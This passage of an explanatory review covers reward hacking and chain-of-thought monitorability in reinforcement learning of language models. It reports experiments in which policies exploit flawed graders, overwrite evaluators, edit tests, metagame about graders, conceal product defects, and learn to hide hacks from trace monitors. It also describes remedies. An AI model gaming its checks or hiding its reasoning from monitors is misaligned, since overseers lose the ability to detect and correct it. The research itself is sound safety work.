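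Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding flaws to a verifier for arithmetic problems. They found that the outcome depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate. According to Gupta and Joshi's account, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct verifier. It fell to 0.6% when the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly". The policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

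Wrongly rejecting answers is usually less harmful than wrongly accepting them, because it withholds reward without rewarding bad behaviour. Policies can still adapt to it in odd ways. For example, one policy learned to answer in Chinese when a verifier rejected answers in English.

Language models used as graders are especially easy to exploit. Some accept a response that is only a colon. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Fine-tuning the grader on known exploits prevented these collapses, but a new search still found text that the improved graders wrongly accepted 9–31% of the time.

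Policies can also exploit programs that score answers. In a set of logic puzzles, the verifier checked only whether the policy labelled the given examples correctly. Trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. A policy that can edit its own tests may earn reward without solving the problem. One small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the programming problems. OpenAI's coding agents also learned to cheat on tests in the 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues.

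*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that, over about 700 training steps, a policy's score from a learned helpfulness reward model rose while its accuracy on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek attributes this to systematic biases in the reward model, from which the policy learns to write responses that score well but that people would not prefer. This can also damage complex reasoning. The paper gives no examples of the responses, so it is unclear which bias the policy exploited.

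DeepSeek could see this failure because it measured performance separately; the reward alone would have suggested progress. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. They propose auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to correct the update. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

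### Hacking that the trace does not reveal

The trace might reveal a hack that a developer can't detect from the reward. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this on three tasks. For each task, they wrote a true reward that matched the instructions and a misspecified reward that favoured different behaviour. Both rewards depended only on the output.

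In the length task, the model had to stay within a limit of roughly 900 to 1,500 words, depending on the model. In the judging task, it divided one point between two labelled responses, one from Gemini and one from Claude, that people had rated equally good. In the coding task, it solved medium and hard LeetCode problems with ten tests each. Yan and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano three times each on every reward. The hack rates below are averages over the three models.

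| Task | True reward | Misspecified reward | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within the limit | Exceed the limit | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Judging | Split the point evenly | Give Gemini's response 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Coding | Pass all ten tests | Pass some tests but fail at least one | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Average | | | 0.05 | 0.87 |

Another language model, gpt-5.6-luna, then served as a monitor. It read the instructions and the trace, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing a different aim from the one it was given. It flagged only 18% of the hacking rollouts. In the length task, the traces included plans to stay within the limit, but the outputs were up to three times as long. In the judging task, the traces rarely discussed favouring Gemini. In some coding runs, the traces shrank to phrases like "Output code".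 The monitor did better when the trace included a draft of the program, because it could look for the bug.

The traces kept discussing the stated task because the models already reasoned about the prompt's instructions before training, and the reward did not discourage this. A trace that announces the hack earns the same reward as one that discusses the instructions if both lead to the same output, so the update does not directly favor the honest trace. The update can strengthen any feature of the trace that helps produce the rewarded output, or change what the model writes after an ordinary-looking trace.

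There is evidence that hacking comes both from the reasoning and from how the models write their answers. Yan and Hewitt had the untrained models write outputs from the hacking models' reasoning traces. In the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit about 90% of the time. The traces often listed many topics to cover, which led to a long response even though the traces never mentioned breaking the limit. In the coding task, the untrained models hacked only about 30% of the time, half as often as the trained ones, so more of the hacking in this task seems to come from changes in how the models wrote their answers.

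Monitorability stayed low on average when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so the conflict between instructions and reward was not the only cause of low monitorability. It improved only for gpt-oss-120b, whose traces listed so many topics that the monitor could predict a long response. A stronger monitor helped in the length and coding tasks but not in judging, where the traces contained little for it to detect.

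These rewards are more perverse than most real ones. A weak test suite rewards correct programs as well as some wrong ones, whereas the misspecified coding reward gives a correct program nothing. The experiment shows that answer-only reward can teach a model to hack without mentioning it, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Training with a description of the reward

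Yan and Hewitt's remedy relies on the models' tendency to discuss their prompts. It requires a completed training run but no prior knowledge of the hack. During the run, they save outputs and rewards for 50 extra prompts. They select the five prompts with the most varied rewards and ask another language model to propose eight descriptions of what the reward favours. They then put each description in an untrained model's prompt and keep the one that raises that model's reward the most. One description for the judging task correctly identified a preference for Gemini's response, regardless of its quality.

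Training then restarts from the original model. For each problem, half of the rollouts include the description in the prompt, and these traces usually discuss it. The update trains the model to produce the same traces without the description in the prompt. The other half of the rollouts omit the description, so that traces that mention it and traces that don't can earn different rewards. If every trace mentioned the description, the comparison within the group would not favour mentioning it.

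Yan and Hewitt measured the effect with two scores from 0 to 1. The hack-detection score (which they call intervention g-mean²) measures how well a monitor flags rollouts that hack and leaves the others alone. The reward-detection score measures how well the monitor can tell whether the model was trained on the misspecified reward, even if a particular rollout failed to hack.

| Task | Hack detection, before | Hack detection, after | Reward detection, before | Reward detection, after |
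|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The average gains are 24 and 42 points. The share of hacks the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%, and coding traces now included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The two scores differ most in coding because a program that fails all ten tests doesn't count as a hack, even if its trace contains a plan to write a bug.

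The method makes hacking easier to see but does little to prevent it. The average hack rate fell only from 0.87 to 0.79, mostly because gpt-oss-120b hacked less in the length task, where its monitorability did not improve. The method also caused false alarms in the judging task, where the description of the true reward called for an even split regardless of quality. Models trained on the true reward repeated this in their traces, and the monitor flagged them even though they were doing what the task intended.

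### Traces about the grader

Some models discuss how they will be graded. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies a part of the reinforcement learning of o3, a successor to o1, that came before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring outside the scenario the model has been given. In one test, o3 was given an impossible coding task and considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

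Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both ability and alignment. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also grew in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model began to search its environment for a grader and to use unusual words, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whatever might be judging it. These words were hard to spot without reading much of the reasoning by hand.

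Metagaming differs from reward hacking. OpenAI saw very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over this period. Its explanation is that thinking about feedback is broadly useful for earning reward. A model that works out what a hidden test will check can use that knowledge to write a better program or cheat.

This may also explain why o3 discussed grading while Yan and Hewitt's models mostly didn't. Their models trained on one task with one fixed reward, so they could learn to earn it without reasoning about the grader. A model trained in many environments has to work out what each one rewards, so reasoning about the grader is more likely to increase its reward. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

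Later alignment training had mixed effects. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where high scores would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

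OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model improved on the log test because it acts for better reasons or because it has stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool, Codex, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

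## Pressure on what the reasoning says

A developer whose monitor can detect cheating in a trace could lower the policy's reward whenever the monitor flags an intention to cheat. This might stop the cheating, or it might only remove the evidence, because a policy can change its trace without changing its behaviour. A reward based only on the answer can have a similar effect indirectly. Traces can also reveal little cheating without any such pressure. Yan and Hewitt's monitor, for example, flagged only 18% of hacking rollouts.

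### Training against a monitor

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first experimental demonstration in March 2025. While OpenAI was training one of its most advanced models, two hacks had spread to nearly every coding environment. A GPT-4o monitor that read the reasoning traces as well as the actions caught 95% of these hacks, while one that read only actions and outputs caught 60%. The team then asked whether such a monitor could be part of the reward.

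They used a less advanced reasoning model for this, in the same kind of coding task. The agent got a small codebase in which some tests failed, and earned reward if it made all the tests pass. The team left the test files editable, although the prompt told the agent not to edit them. A rollout counted as cheating if its final code passed every test but failed at least one after the team undid the agent's changes to the tests. This measure misses other kinds of cheating, so it gives a lower bound on how often the agent cheated.

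The baseline agent, rewarded only for passing tests, cheated more and more as training went on. Its reasoning trace showed the cheating so openly that, halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the trace flagged nearly every cheating rollout (a recall close to 1).

A second agent earned reward only if it passed the tests and its trace did not trigger the monitor. Throughout training, it produced honest solutions more often than the baseline agent and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and late in training the monitor's recall had fallen to near zero. The team could tell that this agent was misbehaving only because they had a separate measure of cheating.

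A calculation shows how one reward can produce both the early gain and the later failure. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time, a hack always passes, and the monitor initially flags 95% of hacks and no honest attempts. Each round of training multiplies the probability of a rewarded rollout by *e*, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1, as in the Kimi update with τ = 1. The honest success rate is held fixed for simplicity.

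| Type of rollout | Average reward | At the start | After 3 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 60% | 79% | 40% |
| Hack, flagged | 0 | 38% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Hack, not flagged | 1 | 2% | 11% | 60% |

At first, most of the probability taken from flagged hacks goes to honest attempts, because they are common. But unflagged hacks receive more reward, so their probability grows faster and they eventually dominate. The monitor's recall falls from 95% to 49% and then to under 1%. Hacking is still less common than it would be without the monitor, when it would reach 97% after eight rounds. A better monitor delays this shift, but unflagged hacks still eventually dominate if the policy ever samples one and hacks receive more reward than honest attempts.

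Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter, sampling up to 32 solutions until one passed. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor outperformed the baseline agent with this filter as well, producing more honest solutions without cheating more. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating began to rise quickly among its accepted solutions but stayed rare among the baseline agent's. A drawback of filtering was that, midway through training, the baseline agent often produced no acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

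Stopping training at the right moment would have kept the gain and avoided the failure. But identifying that moment requires a measure of cheating that doesn't depend on the monitor. The team had one only because it had built the tasks around an exploit that a program could detect.

### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

The OpenAI result leaves open whether another reward could keep the trace informative despite pressure from a monitor's verdict to make it less so. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much easier the answer is to predict from the problem and trace together than from the problem alone.

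They estimate it from the group of rollouts that GRPO already samples. For rollout *i* in a group of *K*, the estimate is

log π(yᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/K) Σₖ π(yᵢ | x, zₖ) )

The first term measures how likely the policy's answer is after its own trace, and the second measures that answer's average probability across all the traces in the group. Suppose an answer in a group of four has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The estimate is then log(0.8 / 0.275), or 1.07. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the estimate is 0, because its own trace makes it no more likely than the others do. Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the answer's length, scale it and cap it before adding it to the reward. JEPO's reward uses the reference answer, but this one uses the policy's own, so a trace can earn it by leading clearly to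 a wrong answer.

Mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. Suppose a monitor wants to predict some property of the answer, such as whether a program cheats. With everything conditional on the problem,

I(answer; trace) = I(property; trace) + I(answer; trace | property)

where I is mutual information. A trace that fixes every variable name in a program but gives no clue to whether the program cheats has a high total and a first term of zero. Anwar and colleagues also prove that reading the trace can raise the accuracy of an ideal monitor by at most √(2 · I(property; trace)). If that mutual information is 0.02, the trace can add at most 20 percentage points.

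They tested the reward on three tasks with flawed verifiers. In MBPP, the policy is given two tests and earns reward for passing them, while a third, hidden test checks whether the program is general. In BigMath, the verifier accepts any negative number as well as the right answer. In the Lean task, the policy translates mathematical statements into the formal language Lean and earns reward if the result compiles, even if its meaning differs from the original statement. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, and a model of the same size served as the monitor. The team steered the policies toward the exploits with a few training examples on MBPP and with hints in the prompt on BigMath.

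| Task | Reward | Monitor accuracy | Hacking | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | Task only | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| BigMath | Task + monitor | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| BigMath | Task + monitor + mutual information | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| Lean | Task only | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Lean | Task + monitor | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Lean | Task + monitor + mutual information | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
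| MBPP | Task only | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| MBPP | Task + monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | Task + monitor + mutual information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |

On BigMath and Lean, disclosure of hacks in the reasoning traces fell under task reward alone. The monitor's accuracy is close to its recall when nearly every rollout hacks, so it missed about two-thirds of the hacks on BigMath. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made disclosure fall faster and further. On MBPP, the policy hacked almost all the time under task reward alone, but its traces still showed the hacks. Disclosure fell only when the reward included the monitor's verdict. The monitor's final accuracy of 28.5% is about what it would score by never flagging anything, since 28% of the rollouts did not hack.

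With the mutual-information reward, hacking fell sharply on all three tasks, so the monitor's high accuracy in those rows is weaker evidence of disclosure than it looks. On BigMath, where only 1.3% of rollouts hacked, a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored 98.7%. A language model also rated coverage, the completeness of the reasoning, from 0 to 4. Coverage rose from 0.81 under task reward to 2.60 with all three rewards on MBPP, and from 0.98 to 2.47 on Lean. It is also an imperfect measure, since on BigMath monitor pressure alone raised it from 2.13 to 3.27 while the monitor's accuracy collapsed.

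The Lean result also held for Gemma-4-12B, a model from another family. With task reward alone, monitor accuracy fell from 73% to 17% over training. It ended at 2% when the monitor's verdict was added to the reward. When the mutual-information reward was added as well, monitor accuracy ended at 51%, and hacking ended at 18% instead of 98%.

An obvious way to game this reward is to copy the answer into the trace. On Lean, 53% of traces contained the complete answer, but the policy often seemed to be drafting it there before giving it as the final answer. Deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points on any of the three tasks. Anwar and colleagues also trained the larger GPT-OSS-120B with prompts that described the reward and, in one case, how to exploit it. A language-model judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of rollouts.

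The mutual information reward was less effective on simple equations, where the policy earned one reward for solving the equation and another for convincing the monitor that it would fail. With only these two rewards, a 3-billion-parameter policy solved almost 60% of the equations while the monitor rejected nearly every trace. Adding mutual information gave mixed results over five runs. In one run, the monitor rejected almost no traces and the policy solved nearly all the equations. Three runs fell in between. In the last, mutual information was highest, yet the monitor rejected nearly every trace and accuracy on the equations fell severely. This can happen because the estimate uses the policy's own probabilities, so a trace can score highly even if no one else can understand it. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of traces, although changing its instructions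 almost fully restored its accuracy.

### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

Trace rewards have damaged monitorability in some experiments but not in others. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, offer a way to predict before training whether this will happen. They split the total reward into a part that depends only on the trace and a part that depends only on the answer. The answer reward determines what the policy has to compute, while the trace reward determines what text it can write along the way. The two parts can be related in three ways.

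| Relation | Definition | Example of a trace reward | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Text that earns trace reward leads to computation that also improves the answer | Reward for sound reasoning steps | Improves |
| Orthogonal | Some text earns trace reward and also describes the computation accurately | Reward for writing in capital letters | No change |
| In conflict | Text that earns trace reward can't describe the computation that the answer reward needs | Penalty for mentioning a hack that the tests reward | Falls |

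Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks, tracking a series of coin flips and writing code that contains a backdoor. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under aligned and orthogonal ones. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize, which the researchers attribute to language models' strong initial tendency to write out the reasoning they are using. This difficulty may explain why some earlier experiments found no loss of monitorability despite an incentive for it.

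The same trace reward can fall into different classes on different tasks. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty was in conflict with the answer reward because the permitted text was too short to show what the model was tracking. On a problem that needs only a few words of reasoning, the same penalty would be orthogonal. This fits the earlier finding by Lewis-Lim and colleagues that only the tightest length target greatly reduced monitorability.

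Classifying a reward is harder when there is more than one way to earn it. In the coding tasks used by Baker and colleagues, an honest solution passes the tests without any reasoning that needs hiding, so the trace and answer rewards conflict only on problems where the agent has to cheat to pass. A developer would therefore need to know how well the policy can do each task honestly, which changes during training. The early gain and later failure in that experiment may partly reflect a mix of problems the agent could solve honestly and problems it could pass only by cheating.

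The framework also assumes that traces start out transparent, and explains how a trace reward can make them less so. It doesn't explain why disclosure fell on BigMath and Lean under task reward alone, since there was no trace reward to create a conflict. It also doesn't cover what happens when the developer penalizes something in the answer.

### How a penalty on the answer reaches the trace

Developers often penalize answers for their content, for example to enforce a usage policy. In 2025, Baker and colleagues warned that these penalties could also affect the reasoning trace, because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer. In July 2025, Marks, Drori and colleagues showed this effect in experiments and named it feedback spillover in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. They proposed two causes and later derived both from the policy gradient.

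Let the reward be T + P, where T is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and P is a penalty of zero or less for some property of the answer. Using the split into a trace term and an answer term, the gradient is

∇J = E[ T · ∇log π(z | x) ] + E[ P · ∇log π(z | x) ] + E[ (T + P) · ∇log π(y | x, z) ]

The second term corresponds to the first cause, conditional feedback spillover. The penalty depends only on the answer, but it multiplies the gradient of the trace's log-probability, so training makes traces that tend to come before approved answers more likely. Because the policy conditions its answer on the trace, an answer is more likely to mention something if the trace has mentioned it.

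Suppose half of the policy's traces mention a shortcut and half don't. Both kinds lead to a correct answer 90% of the time. The answer mentions the shortcut 80% of the time after a trace that mentions it, and 20% of the time after a trace that doesn't. The penalty for a mention in the answer is 1.

| Trace | Task reward | Average penalty | Total | Advantage | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
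| Mentions the shortcut | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Does not mention it | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0 |

The update makes the open traces rarer, although nobody scored them and they solve the task just as well. The last column shows the effect of reward targeting, a remedy that deletes the second term of the gradient. The task reward then applies to the tokens of both the trace and the answer, but the penalty applies only to the answer's tokens. Masking the trace is more drastic because it also deletes the first term.

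Reward targeting doesn't affect the second cause, parametric feedback spillover, which acts through the last term. That term changes parameters to alter the answer, but the same parameters also produce the trace, so a policy that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may come to avoid it everywhere. This probably shortened the masked traces in the moral-dilemma experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues.

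The remedy for shared parameters is to use two separate models, as Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed earlier. One model, the "mind", writes the trace, and the other, the "face", reads it and writes the answer. The last term then changes only the face. But the second term still trains the mind to write traces that help the face avoid the penalty, so each remedy blocks only one of the two routes.

| Training | Penalty affects the trace's credit | Answer training changes the model that writes the trace |
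|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes |
| Reward targeting | No | Yes |
| Separate models | Yes | No |
| Both remedies | No | No |

Both remedies remove the penalty's influence on the trace, but the task reward can still change it. The remedies can't restore information that the task reward gives the policy no reason to write down.

### Spillover in experiments

In their first experiments, Marks, Drori and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles. In one setting, the model explained its answer to a logic puzzle and lost reward each time the explanation used the word "detector". The word also became rarer in the trace, and in some runs it disappeared. In another setting, the model had access to a terminal and a program that checked its answer. The team had altered the stored solution so that honest work could never match it, so the model could pass only by reading the solution from the program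 or changing the program. Penalizing the phrase "ground truth" in the output almost eliminated it from the trace without reducing task performance.

A penalty on one word may do little more than make that word less likely everywhere. The researcher Tomek Korbak pointed out in response that this wouldn't work for more complicated content. The team had also tried a penalty from a language model that judged whether the output discussed reading the checking program. The judge's penalty score for the trace fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13, although that score never affected the reward. The pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty.

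Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind considered this last result less alarming than it might seem, because the exploit needed little or no reasoning, the model could not earn reward without the exploit, and the team had designed the penalty to cause the effect. The lower pass rate could mean that rewards of this kind are uncompetitive, or that the penalty had reduced some of the bad behaviour. Luke Marks replied with a run four times as long, in which the score for the trace fell to 0.05 while the pass rate reached 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs. This single run is weak evidence against the idea that low disclosure must reduce performance.

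The team later tested both remedies in three environments, averaging ten runs of each kind. Each task was meant to require the behaviour that the penalty targeted, so a high task reward with little sign of that behaviour in the trace indicated that the model had stopped disclosing it.

| Environment | What the penalty looks for in the answer | With the penalty alone | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
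| Terminal task, Qwen3-8B | Mentions of the checking program | Nearly always solves the task; trace mentions reading the solution less often | Disclosure fully restored; reward stays high |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | The fully expanded derivative | Expanded derivative vanishes from the trace | Most of it returns; same reward |
| Questions with a hint that gives the answer, Qwen3-4B | Mentions of the hint | Still uses the hint; trace mentions it much less often | Disclosure close to the level without a penalty; reward close to zero |

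The remedies worked well in the first two environments. With hinted questions, each remedy alone kept the hint visible in the trace but lowered the reward, and using both reduced the reward to nearly zero. A total reward near zero could mean that the answers were wrong, or that they were right but the penalties cancelled the task reward. In either case, the policy had not learned the rewarded behavior, so keeping the hint visible was of little use.

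These experiments show spillover whenever the output penalty fell and the task reward rose, but they don't measure how strong it is in large models trained on thousands of tasks. Korbak expected it to weaken with model size and more reasoning training, and the Marks and Drori team recommends testing this on the most advanced models. The penalized text was also easy to leave out. The factoring task came from a study by Emmons and colleagues of whether models can evade monitors when they need the trace to do the work, but the Marks and Drori team accepts that the model didn't have to write down the reasoning that disappeared in its own experiments.

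Reduced disclosure can also spread beyond the tasks used in training. *Learned Chain of Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B against a monitor that read its traces. The model hacked almost as often as possible on the training tasks while the monitor flagged almost nothing. It continued to hack on unfamiliar tasks, including medical questions that tested whether it would flatter the user, and detection stayed near zero. The paper reports that supervising only the output can also reduce disclosure in a way that carries over to unfamiliar tasks. The published graphs for training against the trace monitor show the clearest of four runs, so they show that the transfer can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

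### The case for leaving traces ungraded

Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning somewhat weaker models or more expensive inference in exchange for keeping strong training pressure off the trace. Developers can achieve some of the goals of grading traces in other ways. For example, if users shouldn't see certain content in a trace, a second model can write them a clean summary.

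OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain of Thought Monitorability* adds two reasons to expect ungraded traces to remain informative. First, a model that never loses reward for what it writes in the trace learns to treat the trace as private. Second, training favors the traces that most help the model reach a high-reward answer, so the trace contains thinking that the model uses.

Spillover weakens the first reason, because a penalty on the answer can affect the trace even if no grader reads it. The second reason is strongest for hard problems that a model can't solve without writing out its work. An exploit such as giving a negative number needs almost no written reasoning, and on BigMath the traces soon stopped revealing it. Answer-only training can also make traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that monitorability can rise early in training with verifiable rewards,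 but that this depends strongly on the data, especially its diversity and whether it includes instruction-following tasks. Leaving traces ungraded therefore removes one known cause of lost disclosure but may not prevent the others.

### The case for careful trace rewards

The argument for grading traces predates reasoning models. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding the process is safer than rewarding the outcome because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Baker and colleagues think their own result complicates this view, since their monitor reward was a form of process supervision but made the traces less informative. They suggest that a developer might grade only part of the trace and leave the rest ungraded.

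The two positions are easier to reconcile if what the trace reward encourages or penalizes matters more than whether there is one. Penalizing incriminating text discourages disclosure, while rewarding informative text encourages the model to disclose at least some of the information that a monitor needs.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* tests the second kind of reward most directly. It uses mutual information as the reward in a separate training stage, after the damage has occurred. This stage has no task reward and no feedback from a monitor, so the policy doesn't learn what any particular monitor looks for. The reward concentrates on the least informative traces, and its gradient applies only to trace tokens. A second term, applied only to answer tokens, limits how much the answers that follow a given trace can change. Without this limit, the policy could raise mutual information by giving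 its traces new, private meanings.

One starting point was a Qwen2.5-7B policy that had learned to hack MBPP problems under pressure from a monitor. The table also includes a comparison run that rewarded longer traces, chosen to match the trace length in the last row.

| Policy | Hacking | Honest success | Hacks flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
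| Length reward | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mutual information, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The share of rollouts with an undetected hack fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because the policy hacked less and shifted toward honest solutions it could already write. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. Longer traces alone had little effect on detection.

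Results were better for a customer-support model based on GPT-OSS-120B, which had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects and to expect a monitor. After the extra stage, it denied a defect in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% before the stage. The same method also restored some of the monitorability lost to length penalties. In a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to write short traces, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions and kept 80% of the token savings. It recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability on AIME problems.

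In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded disclosure more explicitly. They built pairs of prompts that differ in one added element, such as a suggested answer, a relevant fact or an incentive to deceive, and trained models to describe the role it played. They compared reinforcement learning, in which language models judged the traces and answers, with two methods in which a copy of the model with extra guidance acted as the teacher. All three methods generally improved monitorability on twelve tasks.

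The size of the improvement depends on the measure. A model may give the suggested answer because of the suggestion, or it may have given it anyway, and only the first case tests whether the trace discloses the influence. Suppose the suggestion raises the rate of the suggested answer from 20% to 80%. At least three-quarters of the suggested answers are then due to the suggestion. If a monitor reports an influence in 60% of all the suggested answers, its detection rate for those the suggestion caused is between 47% and 80%, according to Fu and colleagues' formulas.

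The usual score, which Yan and Hewitt also used to detect hacks, takes the upper end of this range. An apparent gain in disclosure can disappear under a stricter score that uses the lower end. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, training a 4-billion-parameter model raised a score based on the upper end by 12.45 points but lowered one based on the lower end by 6.22 points.

Neither project shows whether such gains last. *Monitorability Is Trainable* doesn't establish how well they survive deliberate attempts at evasion or further training, which a developer would normally want for capability. Its method also can't rule out that a policy will learn to produce informative-looking traces selectively. The evidence against penalizing incriminating text is stronger, since Baker and colleagues, Anwar and colleagues, and Kaufmann and colleagues all found large losses of monitorability under that kind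 of pressure.

Small effects are harder to confirm or rule out. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that OpenAI's accidental trace grading could have had an effect on the grader that was too weak for its tests to detect but strong enough to damage monitorability substantially.

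## What developers report about their own training

Outsiders can't see which text a company passes to its graders, so they rely on what developers publish. The table compares six models by how the developer checks correctness, whether a learned reward model reads the trace, and which reward terms depend on the trace's form. "Not stated" means the published description of the reward doesn't specify this.

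| Model | What checks correctness | Does a reward model read the trace? | Terms for form |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Rules and test cases | Safety model: yes. Helpfulness model: no | Language, tags |
| Kimi k1.5 (January 2025) | Test cases; a grader model for mathematics | Not stated | Length, repetition |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Programs and test cases | Not stated for search tasks | Length |
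| MiniCPM-o 4.5 (April 2026) | Rules and a judge model | Not stated | Length, format |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Reward code, in some cases with preference models | By mistake, in some environments | Generally none |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Rules and test cases | Not stated | Length |

Nearly all the rewards that these developers deliberately applied to the reasoning trace depend on its form. R1's safety reward is the clear exception, because it depends on the trace's content.

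### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used only rules and test cases to reward answers in mathematics, programming and logic, to avoid reward hacking. No rule can identify a good reply to a general request, such as a writing task, so DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

The helpfulness model reads only the final summary, the part of the response written for the user. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in average score. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek-V3 had to write its own answer before comparing the two. DeepSeek also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall,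 so that the reward model would not learn to favour long or short ones.

The safety model scores the whole response, including the trace. DeepSeek trained it on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. Every general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and the response to it earns only that set's reward. Among general prompts, the content of a trace therefore affects the reward only on safety prompts.

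Suppose a user asks how to make a poison, and two rollouts end in the same refusal, but the trace in one of them first works out part of the recipe. A reward model that reads only the summary has to give both the same score. The safety model also reads the trace, so it can give the rollout with the partial recipe a lower score, and the update then makes such traces rarer. This protects people who read the trace, but it could also teach the policy to leave harmful considerations out of the trace while they still influence its answers. Whether that happened in R1 is unknown.

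R1's second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness reward scored only the summary, but training on the summary can still change the reasoning trace, an effect called feedback spillover.

Peer review is one reason so much is known about R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team responded to reviewers by adding technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks unless developers share much of the process.

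### Kimi k1.5's grader and length reward

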